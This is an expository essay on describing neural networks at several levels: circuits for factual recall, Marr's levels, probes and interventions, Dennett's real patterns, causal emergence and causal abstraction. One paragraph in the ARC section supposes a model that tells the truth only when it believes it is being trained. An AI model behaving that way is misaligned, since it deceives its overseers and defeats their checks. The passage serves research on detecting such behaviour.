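# Levels of description for neural networks, and how to tell whether part of a network implements a belief or a goal

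## How neural networks are described: weights, circuits, features and behaviour

A neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs by arithmetic on a large collection of numbers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers, adjusting them little by little until the outputs score well on some objective. For a language model, the basic objective is to predict the next piece of a text. Anyone who has the file of trained numbers can inspect every calculation the network makes. But the file may hold billions of numbers, and researchers mostly cannot tell from them what the network will do or why.

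People therefore describe networks in coarser terms too. Researchers who study the insides of trained networks talk about circuits and algorithms, and users talk about what a model believes or wants. Each is a level of description, meaning a choice of variables for describing the system.

### From text to prediction

Most current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For example, one common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces these with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291 (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

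That list is the starting point of the residual stream, the running list of numbers at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. Every layer reads from it and adds a result back in, but the stream itself does no processing.

A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. It consists of several heads working in parallel, and each head scores the tokens so far for relevance and copies across a mixture of information in proportion to the scores. Keller and Eisenmann's illustration is the word "bat", whose list of numbers may at first reflect both the animal and the sport. If "baseball" came earlier in the text, attention can bring that in and the animal drops out. The second part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately: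 it multiplies the list by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function (such as setting negative numbers to zero) and multiplies by another matrix. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, with a rescaling step left out, layer ℓ computes

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after the layer and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has added its share. Because layers only ever add, the final stream equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the heads and MLPs along the way. This is what lets researchers ask how much any one component contributed to an answer.

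After the last layer, the model multiplies the list at the final position by one more matrix to get a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary. It turns the scores into probabilities with the formula $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. To write a text, it picks a token, appends it and repeats the process.

The matrices are the weights. Training sets them, and they stay the same whatever the prompt. The activations are the numbers the network computes as it turns a prompt into an output, so they differ from prompt to prompt. A belief that Paris is in France, if a model has one, could therefore be in the weights, which make the information available whenever Paris comes up, or in the activations, which carry it while the model processes a sentence.

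### One completion, four descriptions

Given the words "Paris is the capital of", a competent language model puts most of its probability on "France". One way to describe how it does this is to write out the arithmetic. For GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 117 million weights, that description is complete, in that it determines the exact probability of every token on every prompt. But finding out what it implies for a new prompt requires running the whole computation, and the description doesn't show which steps mattered.

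A second description picks out a circuit, a set of components and connections that together produce the behaviour. The best-studied circuits here are for the mirror-image prompt, "The capital of France is". In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) combined 15 phrasings of this prompt with 15 countries and ran the resulting 225 prompts through GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. To find the heads that mattered, they replaced a head's output with its average over prompts about many countries and measured how far the score of the right capital fell. Two heads had the largest effects, one in layer 9 and one in layer 10. Both attend mainly to the country's name and carry it to the final position, where a late MLP adds a vector that shifts the stream towards the capital. Lv and colleagues compare this to calling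 a function, get_capital(X), although the layer 9 head can already map some countries to their capitals without the MLP.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a different circuit for the same kind of prompt in a deeper model. Early and middle MLPs build up information at the position of the country's name, and later heads fetch the capital from that position. Roughly, the first circuit moves the country before looking up the capital, and this one does the lookup first.

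That difference disappears at the level of the algorithm. Both circuits look up the capital of the country, and for "Paris is the capital of" the corresponding algorithm is "look up the country of the city". Wang and Xu (2025), in *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, tested a description of this sort in two models of about seven billion weights, Llama 2 and Mistral, and found evidence for it. They treated the subject of a prompt as the input to a function, the relation as the function itself and the answer as the value it returns. They located activations for each of the three and swapped them between prompts. If the description is right, swapping in only the subject's activations should produce the new subject's answer to the old question. For example, if activations from Tokyo replace those from Paris, the model should say "Japan". Swapping in only the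 relation's activations should produce the old subject's answer to a new question.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of looking inside networks, includes a model of city facts in which the network works out a city's country, continent and language, then outputs whichever one the prompt asks for. An algorithm that worked out only the requested fact would give the same answer to every prompt. Only the first algorithm would work out the continent of Paris when the prompt asks for its country or language.

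The experiments also reveal details missing from both algorithms. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) found that the relation begins to determine the output in the middle layers, and the specific item only in the late ones. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that, for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the MLPs together boost the names of countries more or less regardless of the landmark. The token they boosted most was "Niger", and "France" was not among their top fifty. Other components have to supply the part that is specific to the Eiffel Tower, so "look up" at best summarises several contributions that add up to the right answer.

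The fourth description is that the model believes Paris is in France. A belief is a propositional attitude, a mental state directed at a proposition. If we say a model has this belief, we are predicting more than one completion. The model should also name the right currency for a weekend in Paris, and disagree when a user says the city is in Belgium. A model could complete "Paris is the capital of" correctly only because the phrase is common in its training text, and then fail at these other tasks. In that case, we might describe the circuit for the completion correctly, but it would still be false to say that the model believes Paris is in France.

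All four descriptions can be true of a single run, but moving from a finer description to a coarser one requires an argument. The arithmetic already predicts everything the belief predicts, and more exactly, so when is it justified to talk of beliefs at all? If the model does believe that Paris is in France, how would a researcher find the carrier of that belief, the part of the network that holds it? And what would show that a candidate implements the belief and does not just vary along with it?

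### Marr's three levels

Cognitive science has faced a similar problem with brains, and it usually starts from a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr published in 1982. Marr held that fully understanding an information-processing system requires describing it at three levels. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level covers the procedure and the representations it works on, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) use a cash register as an example. At the computational level, it does addition. Its algorithm depends on how it represents numbers, and with decimals it adds the last digits first and carries. Its implementation may be gears or silicon.

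Marr's example was bird flight, and *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) repeats it. Aerodynamics explains why a wing gives lift, while a study of feathers and muscles explains how a particular bird gets it, and neither explanation can replace the other.

A language model's literal hardware is a computer chip. As Keller and Eisenmann point out, engineers understand both chips and the matrix multiplications they perform very well. But they lack an account of what the trained weights accomplish, so "implementation" in this field usually means the network's weights and activations rather than the chip.

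Circuits are hard to assign to a single level. Keller and Eisenmann place the study of single neurons at the implementation level and circuits at the algorithmic level, whereas He and colleagues count circuit studies as implementation. The disagreement is mostly about whether one is thinking of a circuit's parts or the procedure they carry out. For example, "heads in layers 9 and 10 affect the answer" describes parts, while "these heads pass the country's name to a lookup" describes a procedure. A typical circuit paper makes both kinds of claim, often with better evidence for the claims about parts.

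Beliefs are harder to assign to a level. The statement "it believes Paris is in France" is near the computational level when it is used to predict the network's answers from what a well-informed speaker would say, and a researcher can test it by asking questions. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) places prompting mainly at that level and describes the algorithmic level as where prompting meets the study of internals. But someone who adds that a pattern of activations *is* the belief makes an algorithmic claim, about a representation and what the network does with it, and an implementation claim, about where the representation is. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* makes the general point that using a formalism does not commit a researcher to a level. The notation "country_of(Paris) = France" may therefore mean only that the network gives this answer, or that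 it has a step that computes it.

### The tools for looking inside

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) distinguish two approaches. Researchers can take the network apart and try to work out what each piece does, or they can start from a concept, such as "country", and look for the pieces that correspond to it. The second approach suits a search for a belief, since the belief supplies the concept. The first can find things nobody thought to look for. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, and researchers understood only afterwards that it worked this way.

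Single neurons are poor units of analysis because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore prefer to describe networks in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input or situation that the network encodes, often as a direction in the space of activations. The further the activations lie along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. Barez and colleagues use the word more strictly, to mean the structure in activation space itself, and only when changing that structure changes the model's behaviour in the matching way.

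To look for a feature, researchers often use a probe, a small separate model trained to predict the property from the network's activations. A probe might take the activations at the word "Paris" and output "France". If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it.

Researchers use interventions for that, deliberately changing activations or weights to see what changes downstream. Lv and colleagues did this when they replaced a head's output. Another kind, the interchange intervention, gives part of the network the values it would have had on a different input, so that part only takes values the network actually produces. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) use it in *RAVEL* to test whether a feature carries one fact about a city and no others. While the model processes "Paris is in the continent of", they set the supposed continent feature to its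 value from a sentence about Tokyo. If the answer changes to "Asia", the feature affects answers about continents. They then make the same change during "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". Their score is the average of how often the targeted answer changes as it should and how often the other answers stay the same.

Steering means intervening on a network to control its output. During a run, a researcher adds a feature's direction to the activations to push the output towards the property the feature represents, or subtracts it to push the output away from that property.

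### A part in detail or the whole in outline

Any description of a neural network that a person can follow leaves most of the network out. It can describe one part in full and omit the rest, or cover the whole network in less detail. The essay *Subsets and quotients in interpretability* compares these two approaches to a chapter of a book and a summary of it.

Let the network compute a function $f$ from inputs $X$ to outputs $Y$. A full explanation of one part tends to give $f$ on some subset of $X$, such as 225 prompts about capitals. A coarse description of the whole network tends to give $q \circ f$, where $q$ sorts outputs into groups, so it predicts only which group an output falls into. "It believes Paris is in France" is a coarse description. It covers an open-ended range of prompts and predicts that each answer will be consistent with Paris being in France, but it doesn't predict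 the wording or the probability. Replacing many fine-grained states with fewer groups and describing the system by those groups is called coarse-graining.

Most circuit research explains part of a network in detail rather than the whole network in outline. The two approaches can coincide, as in the network that learned modular addition, where the part that researchers explained accounts for nearly everything the network does. Each approach can also be used to check the other. For example, closely examining a few dozen early neurons is a good test of the claim that an image classifier detects curves in its early layers and assembles them into objects later.

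A detailed account of one part of a network can miss other parts that can do the same job. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They looked for small sets of layers that could do the necessary work on the name while every layer skipped along the way received activations from a prompt about somebody else. For about 80 per cent of the facts in each model, they found a second set of layers that also produced the right answer. It is unclear whether the models use these backups in ordinary runs, but a researcher who had traced only the first set could not infer that disabling it would remove the fact. The less detailed claim that the model can retrieve Merkel's mother tongue is true whether or not it uses a backup.

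A reader of *Subsets and quotients in interpretability* replied that broad, high-level models of a network are partial too, because they hold only within some domain. That seems right, and it applies to belief. A network that places Paris in France when answering a geography question may place it elsewhere when continuing a fantasy novel, so anyone who says the network believes Paris is in France has to specify which prompts count.

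In the essay's sense, a coarse description must also describe the algorithm that the network actually uses, so a simpler function fitted to the network's outputs does not qualify. A belief inferred only from a model's answers does not meet that standard unless some grouping of the network's internal states plays the role of the belief. Causal abstraction, the formal version of this condition, requires interventions on the coarse description and on the network to have matching effects.

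## What makes a coarser description worth having

Coarse descriptions of a neural network are useful because they leave out detail, but most choices of what to leave out don't produce a useful description. For example, sorting a network's activations by whether their third decimal place is odd or even is a coarse-graining, but it would almost certainly not help predict anything of interest.

Philosophers and scientists who study complex systems have proposed several tests of whether a grouping is good: whether the description is shorter than the data, whether its variables predict their own future, and whether causes become more reliable when described in its terms.

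### Shorter than the data

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett approaches the question of whether beliefs are real by first asking when a pattern in data is real. His example is a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots. In each row, a program prints ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, to form five black bars across the picture, and then adds random errors. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot, to record whether it is black or white. If only a few dots are wrong, sending the rule and a list of exceptions takes fewer bits. Dennett's criterion is that a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot listing, whether or not anyone can think of it.

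The saving depends on the error rate. Suppose a string of $n$ bits follows a rule except for a fraction $p$ of errors at random places. A receiver who knows the rule and the error rate needs about $nH(p)$ further bits to reconstruct the string exactly, where

$$H(p) = p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

For a string of 1,000 bits with 1 per cent exceptions, an efficient code uses about 6.6 bits for each of the ten exceptions and about 0.0145 for each of the other 990 bits, or 81 bits in total plus the rule. With 10 per cent exceptions, the total rises to 469 bits plus the rule. A plain list of exceptions would be longer, because giving a position in a string of this length takes about ten bits, so listing a hundred exceptions would take about as many bits as sending the whole string. At 50 per cent, the rule saves nothing with any code. Dennett's noisiest picture is like this.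 The same program made it, but nobody can see the bars, and mentioning them doesn't shorten the description.

Dennett then turns to the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two "on" neighbours stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. Applying this rule predicts every later state of the grid exactly. But people who watch the grid soon start to talk about gliders, which are five-cell shapes that travel diagonally, and eaters, which can destroy a glider in four steps. Gliders are not part of the rule, which covers only individual cells, and those never move. "That glider will hit the eater" is still a good prediction that takes almost no calculation, although stray debris can make it false.

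One could even build a general-purpose computer out of such shapes, using about ten trillion cells by one estimate, and have it play chess. Someone who knew this could often predict what the grid would do by working out the best move, instead of calculating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. Dennett calls this way of predicting, which treats the system as an agent with beliefs and goals, the intentional stance. He thinks beliefs are patterns of this kind. On this view, a language model would really believe that Paris is in France if that description summarised its answers with few enough exceptions.

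Critics ask whether such a pattern is really in the system or is only useful to an observer. Part of Dennett's answer is that it depends on the observer. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who predict what a woman called Ella will do by attributing different beliefs to her. Their predictions mostly agree, and each person sometimes fails where the other succeeds. Dennett thinks both could do equally well in the long run, and that there might be no further fact about which beliefs Ella really has. *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* (Dewhurst, 2020) discusses a stricter definition from the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross. They require that a real pattern also make it possible to track something about the system that an observer in some physically possible position would otherwise miss, which rules out patterns that are only shorthand.

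By Dennett's test, a model could believe that Paris is in France even if no part of the model carried that belief, which is a further problem for anyone looking for beliefs inside a network. Dennett made a second set of pictures by scattering dots around five centres, then repeatedly choosing a small window at random and changing all its dots to the majority colour. Bars appeared, although no step printed a bar. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the pattern also exists in structures in the brain. Dennett disagrees, and thinks it can be rational to use the simplest description regardless of which process produced the data.

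Researchers who study circuits usually want more than this. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) also connect explanation with compression, but they point out that a zip file is compressed but explains nothing. They require each step of an explanation to match the network's activations at the corresponding layer.

### Variables that predict their own future

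A short description can still constantly require information from a finer level. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) look for descriptions that don't require this information. Their example is a computer running the instruction c = a + b. The value of c depends on a and b, but not on the details of the transistors that store them, so a programmer can ignore the transistors.

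Let $X_t$ be the fine-grained state of a system at time $t$, and let $Z_t = f(X_t)$ be the group that this state belongs to. The coarse description is informationally closed if

$$I(\text{past of } Z;\ \text{future of } Z) = I(\text{past of } X;\ \text{future of } Z)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The equation means that someone who already knows the history of the groups could not predict their future any better by learning the fine details.

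Suppose a system has four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it goes to 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. From state 4, it always stays where it is. If we group the first three states together, the description is closed, because the system never leaves the group it starts in, whichever state it is in. If we instead group 1 with 2, and 3 with 4, the description is not closed, because knowing the exact state improves the prediction. At the next step, a system in the group {3, 4} will certainly still be in that group if it is now in state 4, but has only a one-in-three chance if it is now in state 3.

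Rosas and colleagues also define causal closure. They sort the histories of $X$ by what each implies about the future of $Z$, then sort the histories of $Z$ in the same way. If the two sets of classes match one to one, any difference between histories of $X$ that affects the future of $Z$ also appears in the history of $Z$, and the description is causally closed. They prove that causal and informational closure are equivalent. The review *Emergence* (2025) explains causal closure in terms of control: changing a program's code reliably changes what the computer does, whatever its individual electrons are doing. But the guarantee about interventions holds only if the researcher observes the whole system. That is hard in a brain, but researchers with access to a neural network can record every activation.

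A weaker property, computational closure, concerns the simplest machine that could generate a process. Each state of this machine is a set of histories that imply the same future. A coarse description is computationally closed if its machine is a coarse-grained version of the full system's machine. The coarse level then carries out part of the full system's computation. For groupings of the form $Z_t = f(X_t)$, every informationally closed description is also computationally closed, but not the reverse.

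A worthless description can still be informationally closed. If we put every state in one group, we can predict the group perfectly. Pure random noise is also closed, since neither its own past nor anything else in the system helps to predict it. Rosas and colleagues therefore compare the machines as well. The machines for random noise and for the all-inclusive group each have a single state, so neither description captures any computation.

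Closure is also a demanding standard for beliefs. A model that believes Paris is in France may still place it elsewhere in a fantasy novel, so knowing more about the model's activations would improve a prediction based on that belief alone. One remedy is to add a second coarse variable for the kind of text the model is writing. If the two variables together predict the model's answers about Paris as well as its activations do, the description is closed over those answers. Otherwise, it still leaves out information that would help predict them.

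### When causes are more reliable at a coarser level

Closure means that a coarse description predicts its own variables as well as the fine one does. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks a coarse description can do better. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, bases this claim on a measure called effective information. To calculate it, we set the system to each of its $n$ states equally often and see where it goes next. Effective information is the mutual information between the states we set and the states that follow:

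$$EI = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{KL}\big(\text{next state after setting } s_i \ \big\|\ \text{next state on average}\big)$$

The term $D_{KL}$ measures, in bits, how much one probability distribution differs from another.

If we set the four-state system to each of its states a quarter of the time, the next state is equally likely to be any of the four. Setting state 1, 2 or 3 only rules out state 4 as the next state, which gives $\log_2(4/3)$, or about 0.415 bits. Setting state 4 determines the next state completely, which gives 2 bits. The effective information is the average, $(3 \times 0.415 + 2)/4 = 0.81$ bits. We then group the first three states and set each of the two groups half the time. Each group always leads to itself, so the effective information rises to 1 bit. Hoel calls this increase causal emergence.

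Effective information is higher at the coarse level because the fine description distinguishes between interventions that have the same effect. Hoel compares the coarse description to an error-correcting code, which gets a message through a noisy channel by treating several signals as the same one. As the group of interchangeable states grows, effective information falls towards zero at the fine level but stays at 1 bit at the coarse level. With seven such states and one fixed state, it is already down to 0.55 bits at the fine level.

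A bad grouping reduces effective information. Grouping 1 with 2, and 3 with 4, lowers it to 0.08 bits. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) gives an example from a small network of logic gates, where one grouping raises effective information from 1.15 to 1.55 and another lowers it to 0.18.

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)* (2017), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that the increase comes from changing the probabilities between the two calculations. If we set each of the four states a quarter of the time, we set the group of three states three quarters of the time, but the coarse calculation assumes we set it half the time. If we use three quarters instead, the coarse description also gives 0.81 bits, so the advantage disappears. More generally, he argued that anyone who knows the fine state can work out which group it belongs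 to, so knowing the fine state can never make prediction worse.

Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, defend equal weights with the example of a light switch. To find out what the switch does, we compare "up" with "down" without giving either position extra weight for the number of atomic arrangements that realise it. This seems reasonable for some questions about networks too. A researcher who wants to know what difference it makes whether a model represents a statement as true or false should give the two cases equal weight, however many activation patterns go with each. But it is then misleading to say that the coarse description contains more information than the fine one, because the figures for the two descriptions measure different things.

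*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) had already revised the theory, partly because of criticism of the uniform distribution. The revised measure combines determinism, which is high when each cause has a predictable effect, with specificity, which is high when different causes have different effects. In Jansma and Hoel's version, determinism plus specificity minus one equals the mutual information between causes and effects divided by its maximum, $\log_2 n$. The results for the four-state system are as follows.

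| Description | Information (bits) | Revised measure |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate states, equal weights | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| {1, 2, 3} and {4}, equal weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| {1, 2, 3} and {4}, weights of ¾ and ¼ | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| {1, 2} and {3, 4}, equal weights | 0.08 | 0.08 |

With the revised measure, the good grouping scores higher than the fine description even with Aaronson's weights, at 0.81 compared with 0.41. This supports Jansma and Hoel's claim that the existence of causal emergence no longer depends on a uniform distribution, although its size still does. But in this example the improvement comes entirely from dividing by the maximum number of bits, since the same 0.81 bits is 41 per cent of the 2 bits that four states could carry and 81 per cent of the 1 bit that two groups could. The revised measure shows that causes are more reliable at the coarse level, but it doesn't refute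 Aaronson's point that the fine state gives at least as much information.

The revision also allows several levels to matter at once. Jansma and Hoel credit each grouping only with its improvement over the best of the finer groupings it contains. In the four-state system, grouping 1 with 2 raises the revised measure from 0.41 to 0.58, so the full group of three gets credit for the remaining 0.42. People describe computers at several levels too, since the circuitry, the machine code and the operating system can all be worth knowing about.

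Another objection, made in *Causal Emergence* (2022), is that Hoel's coarse variables make interventions ambiguous. Hoel treats setting a group as an average over setting each of its members. If we "set" the system to {3, 4}, the result depends on which of the two states we produce, and the average hides this. According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), the original theory used the groupings that maximised effective information, regardless of how much this might damage closure, and later work required the coarse states to predict the fine ones to a set accuracy. Hoel's 2025 paper discarded groupings whose dynamics did not match those of the fine level. Jansma and Hoel dropped this check because they found it made little difference to their results.

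Dewhurst accepts that effective information identifies useful descriptions but denies that it reveals any additional causal power. He argues that intervening on a group of states also means intervening on the individual states, and that redescribing a system does not change it. He concludes that Hoel has found a way to identify patterns of Dennett's kind. That is a more modest result, but it is enough for choosing how to describe a network.

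### From four states to a language model

The worked examples in this research are much smaller than a language model. Rosas and colleagues study cellular automata, random walks and recurrent neural networks that model memory. The largest systems in *Engineering Emergence* have 40 states. Hoel lists applications of the earlier theory to brain scans and gene networks. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) uses a different measure, which compares how well a property of the whole system predicts its own future with how well the separate parts predict it. Other researchers have used that measure to study internal representations in machine learning. But it counts the same information several times when the parts share it, so it tends to miss emergence in large systems. The paper corrects for this and tests the correction on flocking, including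 simulated flocks of ten. None of these papers measures emergence in a large language model.

Doing this for a language model is difficult for two reasons. First, the number of possible groupings grows quickly, from 15 for four states to 4,140 for eight. A language model's residual stream has hundreds or thousands of continuous values at every token position, so researchers could not try every grouping and would need another way to find candidates. Second, researchers have to choose which interventions to use. Setting every combination of activations equally often would mostly put the network into states it never reaches when processing text. Interchange interventions avoid this by using values from real inputs, but then the result depends on which inputs the researcher chose. Aaronson's objection therefore matters even more for a language model than for a system with four states.

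### Where to start

These measures cannot yet pick out the best level for describing a large network, so researchers have to choose one on other grounds. Hendrycks and Hiscott argued in a 2025 essay for working from the top down, starting with the behaviour and large-scale representations of the whole network. They warned that it may be impossible to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for a person to understand. On this view, a list of circuits leaves out what people most want to know, because the important properties belong to the whole system.

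Dennett made a similar argument about brains. The philosopher Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs with something better. Dennett agreed that describing the brain in terms of neurons would predict more of the exceptions, but thought such a description might be too cumbersome for anyone to want to use.

Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, see Hendrycks and Hiscott's warning as part of a wider pessimism about explaining complex behaviour. They reply that linguists have already found patterns, such as the grammatical relations between distant words, that help explain language in both brains and models. Researchers using probes and interventions have found hierarchical sentence structure inside language models. This is a good answer to the claim that nothing inside a model can be understood. It is also a success for the top-down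 approach, because linguists had worked out the concepts before anyone looked for them in a network.

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted an approach it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and now judges methods by whether they help with concrete safety problems. If a simple probe solves the problem, a fuller account of the mechanism may not be worth the effort. The team objects that more ambitious research can go on for years without anyone learning whether it is useful.

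The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, is pursuing full explanation. Its returning executive director made the case for this in *Returning to ARC* (2026). For ARC, explaining a behaviour means predicting it by analysing the computation, as a physicist might work out why simulated billiard balls collect on one side of a table. Nobody can do this for a current language model. One can measure a model's success rate on a thousand maths problems, for example, but nobody can derive that rate from how the model works.

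ARC thinks the top-down approach misses why a behaviour occurs, and therefore the conditions under which it will stop. Suppose a model tells the truth only when it believes it is being trained. During training, "this model tells the truth" is a short description with no exceptions, but it would fail the first time the model concluded that training was over. An explanation of why the model gives true answers during training could reveal the problem in advance. A top-down researcher might also find the problem by looking for a representation of "I am being trained", but only if they thought to look for one.

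ARC's plan assumes that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which the essay considers very likely. The plan also depends on finding that explanation being not much harder than finding the behaviour in the first place, and the essay gives this less than even odds. It gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes human researchers obsolete.

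Hendrycks and Hiscott's warning applies less directly to ARC than to most research on circuits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that such research can succeed only if people can understand the algorithms that networks learn. ARC hopes to find explanations by automated search, much as training finds the networks themselves. It hopes to use these explanations to predict and correct a model's behaviour, which could work even if they were far too long for anyone to read. But people might not be able to learn from them what the model believes, because that would still require a coarser description.

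## When a network implements an algorithm

Suppose a researcher describes a network at a coarser level, as an algorithm that would explain its answers. The answers cannot show that the network implements (carries out) this algorithm, because a different algorithm might give the same answers. Whether the network implements it has to depend on what happens inside the network.

Philosophers first proposed that a physical system implements a computation if its states can be paired with the computation's states so that every step in one mirrors a step in the other. Critics argued that such pairings are too easy to find. David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the parts of the system must also affect one another in the way the parts of the computation do. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define this idea exactly using causal abstraction,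 a theory of when two causal descriptions at different levels of detail agree.

### Variables, mechanisms and interventions

A causal model consists of variables and mechanisms. Each variable has a set of possible values, and its mechanism computes its value from the values of other variables. The main example in Geiger, Harding and Icard is an algorithm with four inputs, $A_1$ to $A_4$, each of which is 0 or 1. It asks whether the first two are the same, whether the last two are the same, and whether those two answers match:

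$$B_1 = [A_1 = A_2], \qquad B_2 = [A_3 = A_4], \qquad C = [B_1 = B_2]$$

The square brackets give 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. Psychologists use a picture version of this task to test for abstract thought, since it requires comparing two relations. Humans and chimpanzees can do it.

An intervention overrides a mechanism. If we hold $B_2$ at 1, the algorithm stops comparing $A_3$ with $A_4$, and everything else works as before. On the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, the first two match and the last two differ, so $C$ is normally 0. Holding $B_2$ at 1 changes $C$ to 1.

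A neural network is a causal model too. Its variables are its activations, and its mechanisms are the arithmetic that the weights specify. We can therefore intervene on both the network and the algorithm and compare the results.

### The same result by two routes

Let $L$ be the low-level model, here the network, and $H$ the high-level model, here the algorithm. The condition is

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

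Here $i$ is an intervention on the network, $L_i$ is the network after that intervention, and Run computes the values of all the variables. The function $\tau$ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and run the algorithm with it. The algorithm is an exact transformation of the network if the two sides are equal for every intervention that $\omega$ can translate.

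Feeding in an input counts as an intervention on the input variables, so the condition requires the network's answers to match the algorithm's. It also covers what would happen if internal variables had different values.

A constructive abstraction is a particularly simple kind of exact transformation. Each variable in the algorithm has its own group of network variables, and the groups don't overlap. An alignment map assigns the values of each group to values of the corresponding algorithm variable. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that any such abstraction can be built by leaving out some of the network's variables, merging others into groups, and then merging values that make no difference. The paper illustrates the last step with a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that crimson caused a peck is misleading, because the bird would have pecked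 at scarlet too.

Causal abstraction also deals with the objection that setting a coarse variable is ambiguous when several fine states correspond to one value, because its condition has to hold for each of those states. If two ways of setting a variable to "different" did not lead to the same answer, the algorithm would not be an abstraction of the network.

### A network that compares pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small network that implements the comparison algorithm. It uses the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(n) = \max(0, n)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The first hidden layer takes differences within each pair of inputs:

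$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$$

If the first two inputs are the same, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 0. If they differ, one of the two is 1. The second hidden layer compares the pairs:

$$g_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4), \quad g_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_3 + h_4 - h_1 - h_2)$$
$$g_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2), \quad g_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_3 + h_4)$$

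The output is

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(g_1 + g_2 - 0.99\,g_3 - 0.99\,g_4)$$

An output of 0 means "yes, the answers match", and anything above 0 means "no".

For the alignment, we pair $B_1$ with $h_1$ and $h_2$, and read $B_1$ as 1 when $h_1$ and $h_2$ are equal. We pair $B_2$ with $h_3$ and $h_4$ in the same way, pair $C$ with $y$, and leave out the second hidden layer. The table shows two ordinary runs and an interchange intervention, in which we run the network on the first input but replace the values of $h_1$ and $h_2$ with those from the second input's run.

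| Run | First layer | Second layer | $y$ | Network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no | same, different: no |
| Inputs 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no | different, same: no |
| Inputs 1, 1, 0, 1 with $h_1$, $h_2$ from 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | yes | different, different: yes |

Both ordinary runs end in "no", but the swap produces "yes", as the algorithm predicts, so the swap cannot have just carried over the second run's answer. The negative weights are essential, because with +0.99 in their place, $y$ would be 1.98 in the last row and the network would answer "no".

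The swap is needed to distinguish this algorithm from a rival that compares the first input with the third and the second with the fourth, then checks whether those answers match. Both algorithms output "yes" exactly when the number of 1s is even, so they agree on all sixteen possible inputs, but they imply different results for the swap. In both ordinary runs, the first input is 1 and the third is 0, so if $h_1$ and $h_2$ carried the rival's first comparison, the answer would stay "no" after the swap.

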